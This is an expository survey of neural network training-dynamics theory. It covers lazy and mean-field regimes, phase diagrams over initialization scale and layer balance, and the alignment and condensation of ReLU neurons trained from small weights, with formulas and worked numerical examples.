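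Each neuron's gradient is proportional to α, so the weights move α times as fast as they would at α = 1. Each unit of movement also changes the output α times as much, so the errors shrink α² times as fast. If we slow time down by α², the errors shrink at a rate that no longer depends directly on α, while the weights move at a speed proportional to 1/α. In these units, the errors obey the usual tangent-kernel equation, with K_t averaged over the neurons in μ_t and without its scale factor. The kernel changes only because μ_t changes, so it changes more slowly as α grows.

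Mei and colleagues compared these errors with those of a network whose kernel stays at K_0. With bounded, smooth activations and fixed output weights, the two differ at time t by at most a constant times

(d + 1)^(3/2) · t²/α.

For d = 100, the first factor is about 1,000, so the bound is useful only when α is much larger than 1,000t². Training both layers adds a factor that approaches 1 as α grows. Because the bound weakens as t² grows, for a given α it is useful only early in training, and the kernel may change considerably later.

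If the average initial output weight is at most of order 1/α, the initial error stays bounded as α grows. If K_0 also has no zero eigenvalues, the population loss goes to zero when α goes to infinity first and t afterwards. Chizat and colleagues had proved only that lazy networks with too few weights to fit every input converge to a local minimum.

The mean-field limit describes how the hidden weights move at infinite width, and α determines how far they move before the network fits its target. The limit alone therefore doesn't imply strong feature learning.

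### No general width or time guarantee

Bach and Chizat note that the global convergence theorem gives no bound on the training time, and that the available estimates of how many neurons are needed to stay close to the limit grow exponentially with time. In 2025, Peyré still describes the required width as unclear, even under suitable assumptions on the data. The lazy theory does provide explicit widths and exponential rates, but only for features that hardly change.

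For some targets, slow training is unavoidable. Na and Yang (2026), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, consider inputs distributed uniformly over the cube [0, 1]^d and activations with bounded slope, such as ReLU. For any whole number r < d/2, they prove that there is a target with r continuous derivatives for which the population loss can't decay faster than

t^(−4r/(d − 2r)).

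This holds at any width and for any number of samples, whether training uses the training loss or the population loss. For r = 2 and d = 20, the exponent is −1/2, so reducing the loss tenfold takes about 100 times as long. For r = 2 and d = 100, it takes about 10¹² times as long.

The proof compares how far training can move the weights with how large they need to be. Along a gradient flow, the integral of the squared speed equals the drop in the loss. The squared distance the weights have travelled by time t is therefore at most t times the initial loss, and their mean squared size grows at most linearly with time. This limits the network's Barron norm, which measures the total size of the neurons needed to produce a function. Na and Yang then show that, for some smooth targets, the approximation error of functions with Barron norm at most κ can't shrink faster than κ^(−2r/(d − 2r)) as κ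 grows. Squaring the error and letting κ grow in proportion to t gives the bound on the loss.

This is a worst-case result, and the proof shows that such a target exists without constructing one. A single ReLU neuron has a finite Barron norm in any dimension, so the bound doesn't apply to it. Functions with more than d/2 + 1 continuous derivatives also have finite Barron norm for ReLU. The theorem rules out a fast rate that holds for every moderately smooth target, but leaves open whether training is fast on targets with simpler structure.

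### Convergence rates with noise

Adding random noise to the weights during training makes it possible to prove a convergence rate. The noise keeps neurons spread over the whole weight space, so every useful direction contains some neurons, and the proof no longer has to assume homogeneity. Noise adds a diffusion term to the continuity equation. The flow then minimizes the loss plus λ∫ρ log ρ, a penalty on concentrated distributions, where ρ is the density of the neurons and λ sets the strength of the noise.

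Mei, Montanari and Nguyen had proved global convergence for noisy training in a general setting, but without a rate. Zhang, Huang and Yu (2022), in *Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that the penalized loss approaches its minimum exponentially fast when both layers train and a suitable penalty keeps the weights from growing too large. They point out that two other proofs from the same year assumed bounded neuron outputs, which excludes networks with freely trainable output weights. Their proof assumes a smooth activation and a loss with bounded slope, such as the logistic loss but not the square loss.

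These results address a slightly different problem from Chizat and Bach's theorem, because the noisy flow converges to the minimum of the penalized loss, which generally differs from the minimum of the original loss. Weaker noise reduces the difference, but the guaranteed rate can then become very slow, because neurons rarely cross barriers in the potential. An exponential rate does not contradict Na and Yang's bound, which applies to training without noise.

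### A finite-width result in one dimension

Marion and Berthier (2023), in *Leveraging the two-timescale regime to demonstrate convergence of neural networks*, avoided the infinite-width limit by training the hidden layer much more slowly than the output layer. Their inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the target is piecewise constant. Each neuron is a smooth step whose position is set by its hidden weight u_j. The network multiplies each step by an output weight a_j, sums the results and adds a constant. The learning rate for the positions is ε times the rate for the output weights.

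For small ε, the output weights are almost always at their best values for the current positions. The remaining loss then splits into a separate term for each jump of the target, and each term involves only the two neurons nearest to that jump. Suppose the target jumps by 1 at v, with the nearest neurons at u_L on its left and u_R on its right. If the steps are very sharp, these neurons move towards v at the speeds

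½ · ((u_R − v)/(u_R − u_L))² and ½ · ((v − u_L)/(u_R − u_L))²,

in units of time that compensate for the small ε. With neurons at 0.4 and 0.6 and a jump at 0.45, the left neuron moves at about 0.28 and the right one at about 0.03. The closer neuron moves nine times as fast and soon reaches the jump, while neurons that are not next to a jump stay where they are.

The theorem covers a target with n pieces whose shortest piece has length Δ. If the positions start out uniformly random and the output weights at zero, training reaches any chosen accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ when

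m ≥ (6/Δ) · (4 + log n + log(1/δ)),

provided that the steps are sharp enough and ε is small enough. For five pieces of equal length and δ = 0.01, this means 307 neurons. The width doesn't depend on the desired accuracy, because the neurons move to the jumps instead of covering the interval ever more finely. The theorem also gives a training time of 6/(ε·h²), where h is the smallest jump.

The proof's weak point is that it requires a very small ε. Its upper limit includes a factor of (m + 1)^(−17/2), which is about 10^(−21) for 307 neurons. Much larger values work in practice. Marion and Berthier recovered the target almost perfectly with ε = 2·10⁻⁵, but with ε = 1 and otherwise identical settings, training left one of the jumps without a neuron. They saw similar differences in higher-dimensional experiments and with ReLU networks, although the proof covers only the one-dimensional case.

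The hidden layer changes slowly in this regime, but training is not lazy. The output weights first fit the target as well as the initial features allow, and the features then keep changing for as long as the remaining error produces a nonzero gradient for the hidden weights.

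## How initial size, width and layer balance decide the regime

NTK and mean-field scaling both start with weights of order one in each layer and differ only in the output scale s. Common initialization recipes give the two layers weights of different sizes, which can also change the regime. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, mapped the regimes across this whole family of initializations. They draw the output weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation β₁ and the entries of the hidden weights from one with standard deviation β₂. β₁, β₂ and s, which they write as 1/α, may each depend on the width m.

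### Two numbers instead of three

Only two combinations of these constants matter. Measure each layer in units of its initial size, so that ā_j = a_j/β₁ and w̄_j = w_j/β₂, and measure time in units of β₁β₂. With e_i = f(x_i) − y_i for the error on sample i, gradient flow becomes

dā_j/dt̄ = −(1/κ') · (1/n) Σ_i e_i κ σ(w̄_j·x_i),

dw̄_j/dt̄ = −κ' · (1/n) Σ_i e_i κ ā_j σ'(w̄_j·x_i) x_i,

where

κ = β₁β₂/α = s·β₁β₂ and κ' = β₁/β₂.

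Every network in the family therefore trains like one with standard normal initial weights, output scale κ, and learning rates of 1/κ' for the output layer and κ' for the hidden layer. (Chizat and colleagues instead use κ for their measure of laziness.) When κ' is small, the output weights start small and change quickly relative to their size.

To compare networks of different widths, Luo and colleagues write both numbers as powers of the width, κ ≈ m^(−γ) and κ' ≈ m^(−γ'). Formally, γ is the limit of −log κ/log m, and γ' is the same limit for κ'. A larger γ means a smaller output scale, and a positive γ' means that the output weights shrink relative to the hidden weights as the network widens.

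The regimes depend on how far the hidden weights move during training, relative to their initial length. In the linear regime, this relative distance goes to zero as the width m grows. In the critical regime, it stays finite and nonzero. In the condensed regime, it goes to infinity, and the neurons gather in a few directions.

### What gradient flow conserves

The boundary between the regimes depends on a law that ties the two layers together. In the original units, gradient flow moves neuron j according to

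da_j/dt = −(s/n) · Σ_i e_i σ(w_j·x_i),

dw_j/dt = −(s/n) · Σ_i e_i a_j σ'(w_j·x_i) x_i.

Multiply the first equation by a_j and take the inner product of the second with w_j. The right-hand sides now differ only in that one contains σ(w_j·x_i) and the other σ'(w_j·x_i)(w_j·x_i). For ReLU these are equal, because σ(z) = zσ'(z). The left-hand sides are half the rates of change of a_j² and ‖w_j‖², so the two squares always change by the same amount, and

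a_j² − ‖w_j‖²

stays constant for every neuron. This is the layer balance. The derivation also works for linear neurons and for any loss that depends on the weights only through the outputs, but it fails for tanh. If the layers learn at different rates η_a and η_w, gradient flow conserves η_w a_j² − η_a‖w_j‖² instead. Finite step sizes and gradient noise break the law.

A layer with small weights can therefore grow a lot while one with large weights barely changes. If a neuron starts with output weight a_j = 0.01 and ‖w_j‖ = 1, and a_j grows tenfold, ‖w_j‖ rises only to 1.005.

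### The boundary

Luo and colleagues find the boundary by estimating how large a target the network can fit near its starting point. If all neurons contributed to the output with the same sign, the output would be about m·s·β₁β₂ = mκ in size. Changing every weight by a fraction r in the direction that helps fit the target changes the output by about r·mκ, so fitting a target of size one requires r ≈ 1/(mκ). For weights of order one, this is the term (m·s)^(−1) in the bound of Chizat and colleagues, which goes to zero as the width grows if γ < 1.

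If γ > 1, the network can't fit the target near its starting point, and at least one layer has to grow. The hidden layer can still stay in place if the output layer does the growing. By the conservation law, ‖w_j‖ hardly changes until a_j becomes comparable to it, so the output weights can rise from β₁ to almost β₂. The output can then reach a size of about m·s·β₂² = mκ/κ', which is large enough if γ' > γ − 1. The boundary is therefore

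γ = 1 for γ' ≤ 0, and γ' = γ − 1 for γ' > 0.

A network with 10,000 neurons, s = 1, hidden weights of size 1 and output weights of size 10⁻⁶ has γ = γ' = 1.5, which lies in the linear regime. To fit a target of size one, the output weights must grow to about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times their initial size, but they remain tiny compared with the hidden weights, which barely move. Swapping the initial sizes of the two layers leaves κ the same but changes γ' to −1.5, which puts the network in the condensed regime. The hidden weights must then grow a hundredfold, so they change during training by much more than their random initial values.

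The output weights of the first of these networks change greatly relative to their initial size, but the network is still a kernel method. The same is true wherever γ ≥ 1 and γ' > γ − 1. The output weights stay much smaller than the hidden weights, so the part of the tangent kernel that contains a_j² remains negligible. The other part depends only on the hidden weights, so training approximates a random-feature model.

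### What the theorems prove

Luo and colleagues proved a theorem for each side of the boundary. Both theorems assume that the inputs lie in the unit cube, with one coordinate fixed at 1 to act as a bias, and that the targets lie between 0 and 1.

On the linear side, the relative movement of the hidden weights goes to zero with high probability, and the training loss decays exponentially. The theorem requires both parts of the infinite-width kernel matrix to have only positive eigenvalues. If γ ≤ 1/2, the network must also start with zero output, because the random initial output would otherwise not shrink with width. Up to a logarithmic factor, the bound on the relative movement is 1/(mκ) for γ < 1 and κ'/(mκ) in the region where only the output weights change much.

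On the condensed side, the relative movement goes to infinity. This theorem assumes that at least one target is 1/2 or more and that training brings the loss down to 1/(32n) or less. The output on that sample must then be at least 1/4. By the conservation law, a neuron can't have a large output weight without also having long hidden weights, unless the output weight was large from the start. An output of 1/4 therefore forces the hidden weights to grow, and their relative movement is at least of order

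√(min(1, κ')/(mκ)).

For κ' = 1 and γ = 1.75, this grows like m^0.375, or about 13-fold between a thousand and a million neurons.

The second theorem is weaker than the first because it assumes that training succeeds. Luo and colleagues argue that this assumption is unnecessary when γ' < 1 − γ, where they expect the output weights to stay near their initial values and the loss to decay exponentially, but they don't prove this. The argument from the linear regime doesn't carry over directly. In that regime, the relevant part of the kernel depends on hidden weights that hardly move, whereas here it depends on which neurons are active on which samples, and this changes as the hidden weights turn. The theorem also bounds only how far the weights travel, and the evidence that they gather in a few directions is experimental.

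### Tests on four points and on MNIST

Luo and colleagues first fitted four points with a one-dimensional input. With 1,000 neurons and both layers starting at size one, the neurons looked almost the same before and after training for γ = 0.5. For γ = 1.75, the neurons that significantly affected the output had gathered at a few orientations. The fitted curve also changed from jagged to straight segments.

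To locate the boundary, they trained networks of 1,000 to 40,000 neurons at many values of γ and γ' and measured how the relative movement of the hidden weights changed with width. The movement followed a power law in width, so the sign of the exponent indicates the regime. The exponent crossed zero close to the predicted boundary. Networks with the same γ and γ' but different α, β₁ and β₂ had very similar exponents, which supports reducing the three constants to two.

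A test on MNIST, with the digit's value as a single numerical target, gave much the same diagram. In further runs on the four points, with up to a million neurons, the clusters of neurons became tighter as width increased in the condensed regime but stayed about the same on the boundary. Clusters also appeared in the condensed regime on MNIST and were clearer further from the boundary.

### Where common initializations lie

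The standard LeCun, He and Glorot (Xavier) initializations set the size of random initial weights based on the number of units in each layer. Luo and colleagues place them on the diagram as follows.

| Initialization | s | Output weights (β₁) | Hidden weights (β₂) | γ | γ' | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1 | √(1/m) | √(1/d) | 1/2 | 1/2 | linear |
| He | 1 | √(2/m) | √(2/d) | 1/2 | 1/2 | linear |
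| Xavier | 1 | √(2/(m+1)) | √(2/(m+d)) | 1 | 0 | critical |
| NTK | 1/√m | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | linear |
| Mean-field | 1/m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | critical |

Xavier initialization falls in the same regime as mean-field scaling. It has no explicit factor of 1/m, but it makes the weights of both layers shrink like 1/√m, so their product shrinks like 1/m.

The exponents describe a trend with width, so they can mislead about a particular network. For LeCun initialization, mκ = √(m/d) and κ' = √(d/m). With 1,000 neurons and the 784 inputs of MNIST, these are 1.13 and 0.89. Mean-field scaling gives 1 for both at every width, so at this width the two networks train in almost the same way, even though they lie in different regimes of the diagram. With a million neurons, LeCun initialization gives 36 and 0.03, far from the mean-field values. A network whose initialization lies in the linear regime is therefore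 lazy only if its width is also large compared with its input dimension.

### A single linear neuron

The diagram describes infinite width, but layer balance matters even for a single neuron. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) solved gradient flow exactly for a network with one linear neuron, f(x) = a·(w·x). Gradient flow conserves δ = a² − ‖w‖² in this network. If δ is positive, the output weight is larger than the hidden weights, and the hidden weights learn faster because their gradient is proportional to a. The paper calls this an upstream initialization and the opposite case downstream.

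Suppose that the inputs are whitened, which means that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions. The loss is then ½‖aw − v‖² plus a constant, where v is the best linear predictor. Let v have length 1. The tangent kernel is

K(x, x') = a²(x·x') + (w·x)(w·x').

The first term treats all input directions alike, and the second favours the direction of w. Since δ is fixed, the current function aw determines both sizes:

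a² = (r + δ)/2 and ‖w‖² = (r − δ)/2, with r = √(δ² + 4‖aw‖²).

If a = 10 and ‖w‖ = 0.1 initially, with w at an angle of 60° to v, the product a‖w‖ is already 1, so w only has to turn. As it does, the kernel hardly changes, because a² stays between 99.99 and 100 and the second term never exceeds a ten-thousandth of the first for unit-length inputs along w. The error falls by 99% within about 0.05 units of time. This is lazy training even though the hidden weights turn completely towards the target, because w is so short that its direction has little effect on the kernel.

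If a = ‖w‖ = 0.1 initially, at the same angle, a² and ‖w‖² both grow from 0.01 to 1. The kernel therefore becomes a hundred times larger, and the direction it weights most heavily turns from the initial w to v. Most of this turn happens before most of the growth. After one unit of time, the cosine of the angle between w and v has risen from 0.5 to 0.91, but a‖w‖ has grown only from 0.01 to 0.04, and it doesn't reach 0.5 until about 2.6 units. The change in direction counts as feature learning, though growth of the kernel alone would not.

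With a = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 10, the output weight learns first. Within about 0.05 units of time it reaches the best fit along the current direction of w, which leaves three quarters of the target's squared length unexplained. w then has to turn, but its gradient is proportional to the small output weight, so raising the cosine from 0.5 to 0.99 takes about 250 units of time. This delay is proportional to |δ|. The kernel now depends mainly on w, so it eventually changes. Kunin and colleagues call this a delayed rich regime.

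In this linear model, a strong imbalance between the layers hinders feature learning, whichever layer has the larger weights. When the output weight is much larger, the model fits the target before the kernel can change, and when the hidden weights are much larger, they take a long time to change direction.

### Linear networks with several outputs

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extended the exact solutions to linear networks f(x) = W₂W₁x, where W₁ holds the hidden weights and W₂ the output weights. They make three assumptions:

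- The inputs are whitened.
- The initial weights satisfy W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI for some number λ. Gradient flow conserves this matrix, so the condition then holds throughout training. Positive λ means a larger output layer.
- The hidden layer has as many neurons as the smaller of the input and output layers.

With one output, the third assumption allows only one hidden neuron, so the model reduces to the one above. The solution comes from treating W₁ᵀW₁, W₂W₂ᵀ and W₂W₁ as blocks of a single matrix. This matrix satisfies a matrix Riccati equation, a quadratic differential equation with a known solution, and its blocks are enough to compute the tangent kernel over time.

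The effect of λ is easiest to see when the initial weights already align with the target's singular vectors, the pairs of input and output directions that the target map connects. Training then changes only the strength of each connection. For λ = 0, a connection with initial strength c₀ and target strength c completes the fraction

(e^(2ct) − 1)/(e^(2ct) − 1 + c/c₀)

of its change by time t, in units that set the learning rate to one. This is an S-shaped curve, and stronger connections rise earlier. If c₀ = 0.01, a connection with target strength 3 is halfway there at t = 0.95, and one with strength 1 at t = 2.31. When |λ| is very large, the fraction is close to 1 − e^(−|λ|t) for both, so they learn at the same speed.

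Whether a large imbalance leads to lazy or delayed rich training depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs. If the network has more inputs than outputs, large output weights make training lazy, because the small hidden weights can learn any linear map the task requires. Large hidden weights lead to delayed rich training, because they give the network access to only some of the input directions. The network first fits what it can from those and then has to turn its hidden weights, which takes a long time. If it has more outputs than inputs, large hidden weights make training lazy and large output weights lead to delayed rich training. With equal numbers of inputs and outputs, either imbalance makes training lazy.

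In these lazy networks, the smaller layer still learns the structure of the task, just as the short vector w turned towards v in the one-neuron model. Dominé and colleagues call this a semi-structured lazy regime, and the learned structure can help with later learning. They trained networks to predict features of living things, then added a new feature and trained it on a single item. Networks with positive λ extended the feature to related items, and did so better as λ grew, although their tangent kernels had changed little during the original training. The hidden layer can therefore contain task-specific structure even when the kernel is static.

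### Why a larger output layer can speed up feature learning with ReLU

In a ReLU network, rotating a neuron's hidden weight vector changes which samples activate the neuron. This alters the hidden-weight part of the tangent kernel, even if the output weights a_j stay fixed and the hidden weights stay small. Rotation has no such effect in a linear network, because σ' is always 1.

How fast a hidden weight vector w_j turns depends on layer balance. Its velocity is proportional to its output weight a_j, and a given velocity can turn a short vector faster than a long one, so the direction of w_j changes at a rate proportional to |a_j|/‖w_j‖. This ratio is 1 when the layers are balanced, whatever their overall size, and can be much higher when the output weights are larger.

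Kunin and colleagues vary the balance δ and the overall size τ separately, where τ² = |a_j|·‖w_j‖. At τ = 0.1, setting δ = 1 gives output weights of about 1 and hidden weights of length 0.01, so neurons turn about 100 times as fast as balanced ones with the same error signal. Setting δ = −1 swaps the two sizes, and neurons turn about 100 times more slowly than balanced ones.

To learn features, a network needs hidden weights that not only turn quickly but also start out short compared with the distance they have to move. Otherwise it can fit its data before the neurons have turned far. By the estimate used earlier for a lazy network, 50 neurons with output weights of ±1 and s = 1 must each move by about 0.04 to raise the output by 1 at an input of length one. This is four times the initial length of 0.01, so many neurons have to change direction, and the kernel changes a lot. But 0.04 is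 small compared with the output weights, so the weights as a whole move by only a few per cent of their total length.

If the hidden weights start larger than the output weights, the neurons keep their directions and the network fits the data by changing its output weights. The kernel stays constant as long as there are enough neurons to fit the data. Otherwise the network enters a delayed rich phase. Kunin and colleagues note that their findings match the infinite-width diagram. Small initial hidden weights correspond to the condensed regime, and small initial output weights to the region where only the output weights change much.

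Layer balance alone doesn't determine the regime. NTK and mean-field scaling use the same weight distributions, so neurons have the same range of balances under both, and only the output scale differs.

### Experiments with unbalanced layers

Kunin and colleagues tested this by training a network of 50 ReLU neurons on 20 two-dimensional samples from a teacher network with three neurons. With balanced layers, the network learned features at τ = 0.1 and trained lazily at τ = 2. With unbalanced layers at τ = 0.1, its neurons aligned closely with the teacher's when δ = 1 but showed no alignment when δ = −1.

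They then used 100 dimensions and 1,000 samples, with τ from 0.1 to 2 and δ from −1 to 1, and averaged over 16 random seeds. The test loss on 10,000 new points was lowest for small τ and large positive δ. In runs ten times as long, the training loss continued to fall, but the test loss and the kernel distance hardly changed. This sweep includes strong imbalance only at small τ, because at τ = 2 even δ = 1 makes the output weights only 13% larger than the length of the hidden weights.

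In the caption of Figure 1(b), which shows these results, Kunin and colleagues describe learning at small τ and large δ as "lazy", almost certainly a slip for "rich". The caption's heading links unbalanced initializations to rapid rich learning, and both their analysis and a later caption about the same experiments attribute rapid feature learning to small τ and large δ.

They also found effects in deeper networks, which their theory doesn't cover. In one test, networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons learned an artificial hierarchical classification task with eight classes. Dividing the first layer's initial weights by a factor between 0.03 and 10, and multiplying the last layer's by the same factor, raised or lowered the number of samples needed. In another test, a one-layer transformer learned modular arithmetic, a task on which networks often memorize the training examples long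 before they generalize. Shrinking the initial embedding weights, which make up less than 6% of the parameters, substantially shortened the time to reach 99% accuracy on new examples.

### Unequal output scales across neurons

All these results give every neuron the same output scale. Caron, Ayed and colleagues (2025), in *Over-parameterised Shallow Neural Networks with Asymmetrical Node Scaling*, drop this restriction. Their network is

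f(x) = Σ_j √q_j · a_j σ(w_j·x), with q_j = u/m + (1 − u)p_j,

leaving out a factor that depends only on the input dimension. The fixed numbers p_j decrease with j and add up to 1, apart from a small correction at finite width. The constant u, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the scale all neurons share equally. Training changes only the hidden weights, and the output weights stay at random values of ±1. If u = 1, every neuron has the scale 1/√m, which is NTK scaling.

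The q_j always add up to 1, as the squared scales do under NTK scaling, but a few neurons can now account for much of the total. With p_j = 6/(π²j²), u = 1/2 and 10,000 neurons, the first neuron has about 30% and the first ten have 47%. Neuron j's speed and the effect of each unit of its movement on the output are both proportional to √q_j, so its weight in the tangent kernel is q_j. At any width, the first neuron has to move to do its substantial share of the fitting, while most of the others have so little weight that they barely move.

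The neurons that barely move guarantee that training succeeds. Caron and colleagues split the kernel into a uniform part with weight u and a second part that comes from the unequal scales. In a wide network, the uniform part stays nearly constant and its smallest eigenvalue remains positive. The second part may change a lot, but it can't push the smallest eigenvalue of the whole kernel below that of the uniform part. So for any u > 0, the training loss of a wide enough network goes to zero exponentially with high probability. The guaranteed rate is proportional to u, and the required width grows like 1/u² as u gets smaller.

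Under this scaling, feature learning survives at infinite width exactly when u < 1, meaning the scale is not uniform. "Feature learning" here means that, for some input, the relative change in the scaled activations doesn't vanish as m grows. Caron and colleagues prove the full equivalence for linear neurons. For nonlinear neurons whose activation always increases, they prove that features change after the first step of gradient descent if u < 1. If u = 1, their convergence theorem for smooth activations limits each neuron's movement to order 1/√m, so the features stay fixed. When u < 1, a network can therefore have fitting guarantees like those of lazy training while its features change. They acknowledge that this definition of feature learning is weak because it doesn't require the new features to help prediction.

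Mean-field scaling also meets this definition, but each neuron's contribution vanishes as the network widens. With unequal scales, the leading neurons keep a finite share of the output, which should make the others easier to remove after training. Experiments on images by Caron and colleagues support this. Networks with more unequal scales kept their accuracy better when they removed the less important neurons.

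When no neurons were removed, unequal scales did not always improve accuracy. When the target was a single ReLU neuron in ten dimensions and the network had 2,000 neurons and 100 samples, all versions fitted the training data almost perfectly, but unequal scales gave a much lower test error than uniform ones. On MNIST and the CIFAR image datasets, the uniform scale gave the best test accuracy.

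## How hidden neurons align when training starts from small weights

In the condensed regime, hidden weight vectors gather in a few directions. For ReLU networks, the equations of a single neuron explain why. While the network's output is close to zero, the errors nearly equal the targets, so the data determine the direction each neuron turns toward. The neuron turns long before it is large enough to affect the output.

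### Why neurons turn before they grow

Set the output scale s to 1 and make the initial weights themselves small. In shorter notation, the gradient-flow equations for a ReLU neuron are then

da_j/dt = w_j·D_j and dw_j/dt = a_j D_j, with D_j = (1/n) · Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) x_i,

where the sum runs over the samples on which neuron j is active. Suppose the two layers are balanced, so |a_j| = ‖w_j‖. They then stay balanced, and a_j never changes sign.

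Now write w_j = r_j u_j, where r_j is the length and u_j the direction. For a positive output weight, the part of dw_j/dt along u_j changes the length. The rest, divided by r_j, changes the direction:

dr_j/dt = r_j (u_j·D_j) and du_j/dt = D_j − (u_j·D_j) u_j.

If the output weight is negative, both right-hand sides change sign. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) use these equations in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks* to separate turning from growth. A neuron's length grows at a rate proportional to its current value, so a tiny neuron takes a long time to become large, but its turning speed doesn't depend on its length.

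Suppose D_j has length 1 and stays constant, and the neuron starts at a right angle to it with length 10⁻⁶. After 3 units of time, the neuron is within 6° of D_j, but its length is only 10⁻⁵. It takes more than 14 units from the start to reach length 1.

### The directions that attract neurons

While the output is near zero, D_j depends only on which samples activate the neuron. A neuron with a positive output weight then climbs the function

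G(u) = (1/n) · Σ_i y_i σ(u·x_i)

on the unit sphere, and one with a negative output weight descends it. G measures how strongly a neuron's activation correlates with the targets. The planes u·x_i = 0 divide the sphere into regions, each with its own set of active samples. Inside a region D is constant and G(u) = u·D, so a neuron can come to rest there only in the direction of D or −D, and only if that direction lies in the region.

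Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, call the strict local maxima and minima of G "extremal vectors". There are finitely many regions, so the number of these vectors is finite and doesn't depend on the width. They proved that, for all starting weights except a set of probability zero, the trained function converges to one of finitely many functions fixed by the data as the initial weights shrink to zero. Each of these functions also results from growing a network one neuron at a time.

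In one experiment, a network of 200 neurons fitted the targets 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 at five equally spaced points. With small initial weights, training usually produced straight lines between the points. The same network with larger initial weights produced a more complicated curve.

This gathering of neurons is called condensation. Neurons with the same direction compute proportional features, so together they act as one neuron, and a wide network behaves like a much narrower one (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*).

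The number of directions hidden neurons can align with, called extremal vectors, depends on the data. With n orthogonal inputs, it grows like 2ⁿ. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) report in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that symmetric inputs with a linear target leave only two directions when there are many samples. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the number stays small whenever a small teacher network generates the targets.

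### Proofs for small but finite weights

Maennel and colleagues worked in the limit of vanishing weights. In *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, Min, Mallada and Vidal (2023) point out that with an initial scale of ε, the neurons stay small only for a time of order log(1/ε), and that the earlier argument didn't show that they finish turning by then.

Min and colleagues proved that hidden neurons align when training starts from small weights, for a classification task where inputs from the same class have positive inner products and inputs from different classes have negative ones. With n training inputs, alignment takes time at most of order log n/√μ, where μ is the smallest absolute cosine between any two inputs. By then, every neuron with a positive output weight is either active on exactly the positive inputs or inactive on all inputs, and the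 same holds for negative output weights and negative inputs. The loss then falls to zero like 1/t, provided that each class has at least one active neuron. The proof requires balanced layers and an initial scale that shrinks exponentially with n.

For regression with orthogonal inputs and balanced layers, Boursier and colleagues followed the whole of training and proved that the loss reaches zero if the initial weights are small enough. The proof assumes that at least one neuron with a positive output weight is initially active on every sample with a positive target, and that at least one with a negative output weight is initially active on every sample with a negative target. With 20 positive targets, only about one random direction in a million qualifies, so the width has to grow exponentially with the number of samples. Boursier and colleagues expect narrower networks to also reach zero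 loss, but with neurons aligned to more distinct directions.

Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, extended the analysis from these special datasets to almost any data drawn from a continuous distribution. Their theorem requires |a_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖ at the start and a function G without saddle points, where neurons could linger. It excludes a small share of neurons that start out pointing almost exactly the wrong way, because these turn arbitrarily slowly at first. Once the weights include the usual factor 1/√m, the required initial scale depends on the data but not on the width, so the theorem also holds in the mean-field limit.

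### Two samples worked by hand

Take the orthogonal inputs x₁ = (1, 0) with target 2 and x₂ = (0, 1) with target −1. A neuron with a positive output weight can start in four ways:

- If it is active only on x₁, then D = (1, 0) and it turns towards x₁.
- If it is active on both, then D = (1, −½) and it turns away from x₂ until only x₁ activates it. It then turns towards x₁.
- If it is active only on x₂, then D = (0, −½) and it turns away until neither sample activates it. Its gradient is now zero and it never moves again.
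- If neither sample activates it, it never moves at all.

In the same way, neurons with negative output weights either gather at x₂ or die. With random initial directions, half of the neurons die.

Suppose one neuron survives for each sample, already aligned, with |a| = ‖w‖ = 0.001. Let p = f(x₁) and q = −f(x₂), so both start at 10⁻⁶. Since p is the square of the first neuron's length, and q the square of the second's, the length equation gives

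dp/dt = p(2 − p) and dq/dt = q(1 − q).

The output at x₁ gets halfway to its target at t = ½ ln(2·10⁶) ≈ 7.3, and the output at x₂ does so at t = ln(10⁶) ≈ 13.8. The network fits x₁ first because ‖D‖ is 1 for x₁ and ½ for x₂. The loss starts at 1.25 and falls by only 2% in the first 5 units of time. It then drops to about 0.25 by t = 9 and doesn't halve again until t = 12.9. If the initial weights are a thousand times smaller, the halfway times roughly double to 14.2 and 27.6, but each drop takes as long as before.

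The pause between fitting the two samples depends on their targets having opposite signs. If the second target were +1, neurons active on both samples would turn towards (2, 1) and fit both at once.

### The staircase in the loss

When training starts from small weights, the loss typically alternates between plateaus and drops. On each plateau, the weights are close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. Training starts near the saddle at the origin, where all weights are zero. In the example, it then passes near another saddle, where the network fits x₁ and the neuron for x₂ is still tiny. This movement is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

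Boursier and colleagues proved that with orthogonal inputs, such an intermediate saddle occurs between fitting the positive targets and fitting the negative ones. With initial weights of size λ, fitting the positive targets takes a time of about ln(1/λ)/‖D₊‖, and fitting the negative ones takes about ln(1/λ)/‖D₋‖. Here D₊ and D₋ are the sums of y_i x_i over the positive and negative targets, each divided by n. In their experiment with 60 neurons and two orthogonal points, ‖D₊‖ was twice ‖D₋‖. Training left the origin after about 5,000 steps and the intermediate saddle after about 11,000, a ratio close to the predicted 2.

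The result is sensitive to its assumptions. In the experiments, the intermediate plateau disappeared when the initial weights were larger. When the inputs are not orthogonal, neurons can keep turning while they grow, so the turning and growth phases overlap.

Linear networks whose layers start with small, balanced weights show a similar staircase, because stronger connections grow earlier. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) contrasts this with spectral gradient flow, an idealized version of the Muon optimizer, which learns all directions at the same speed and doesn't pass through these saddles. The staircase therefore depends on gradient flow as well as small weights.

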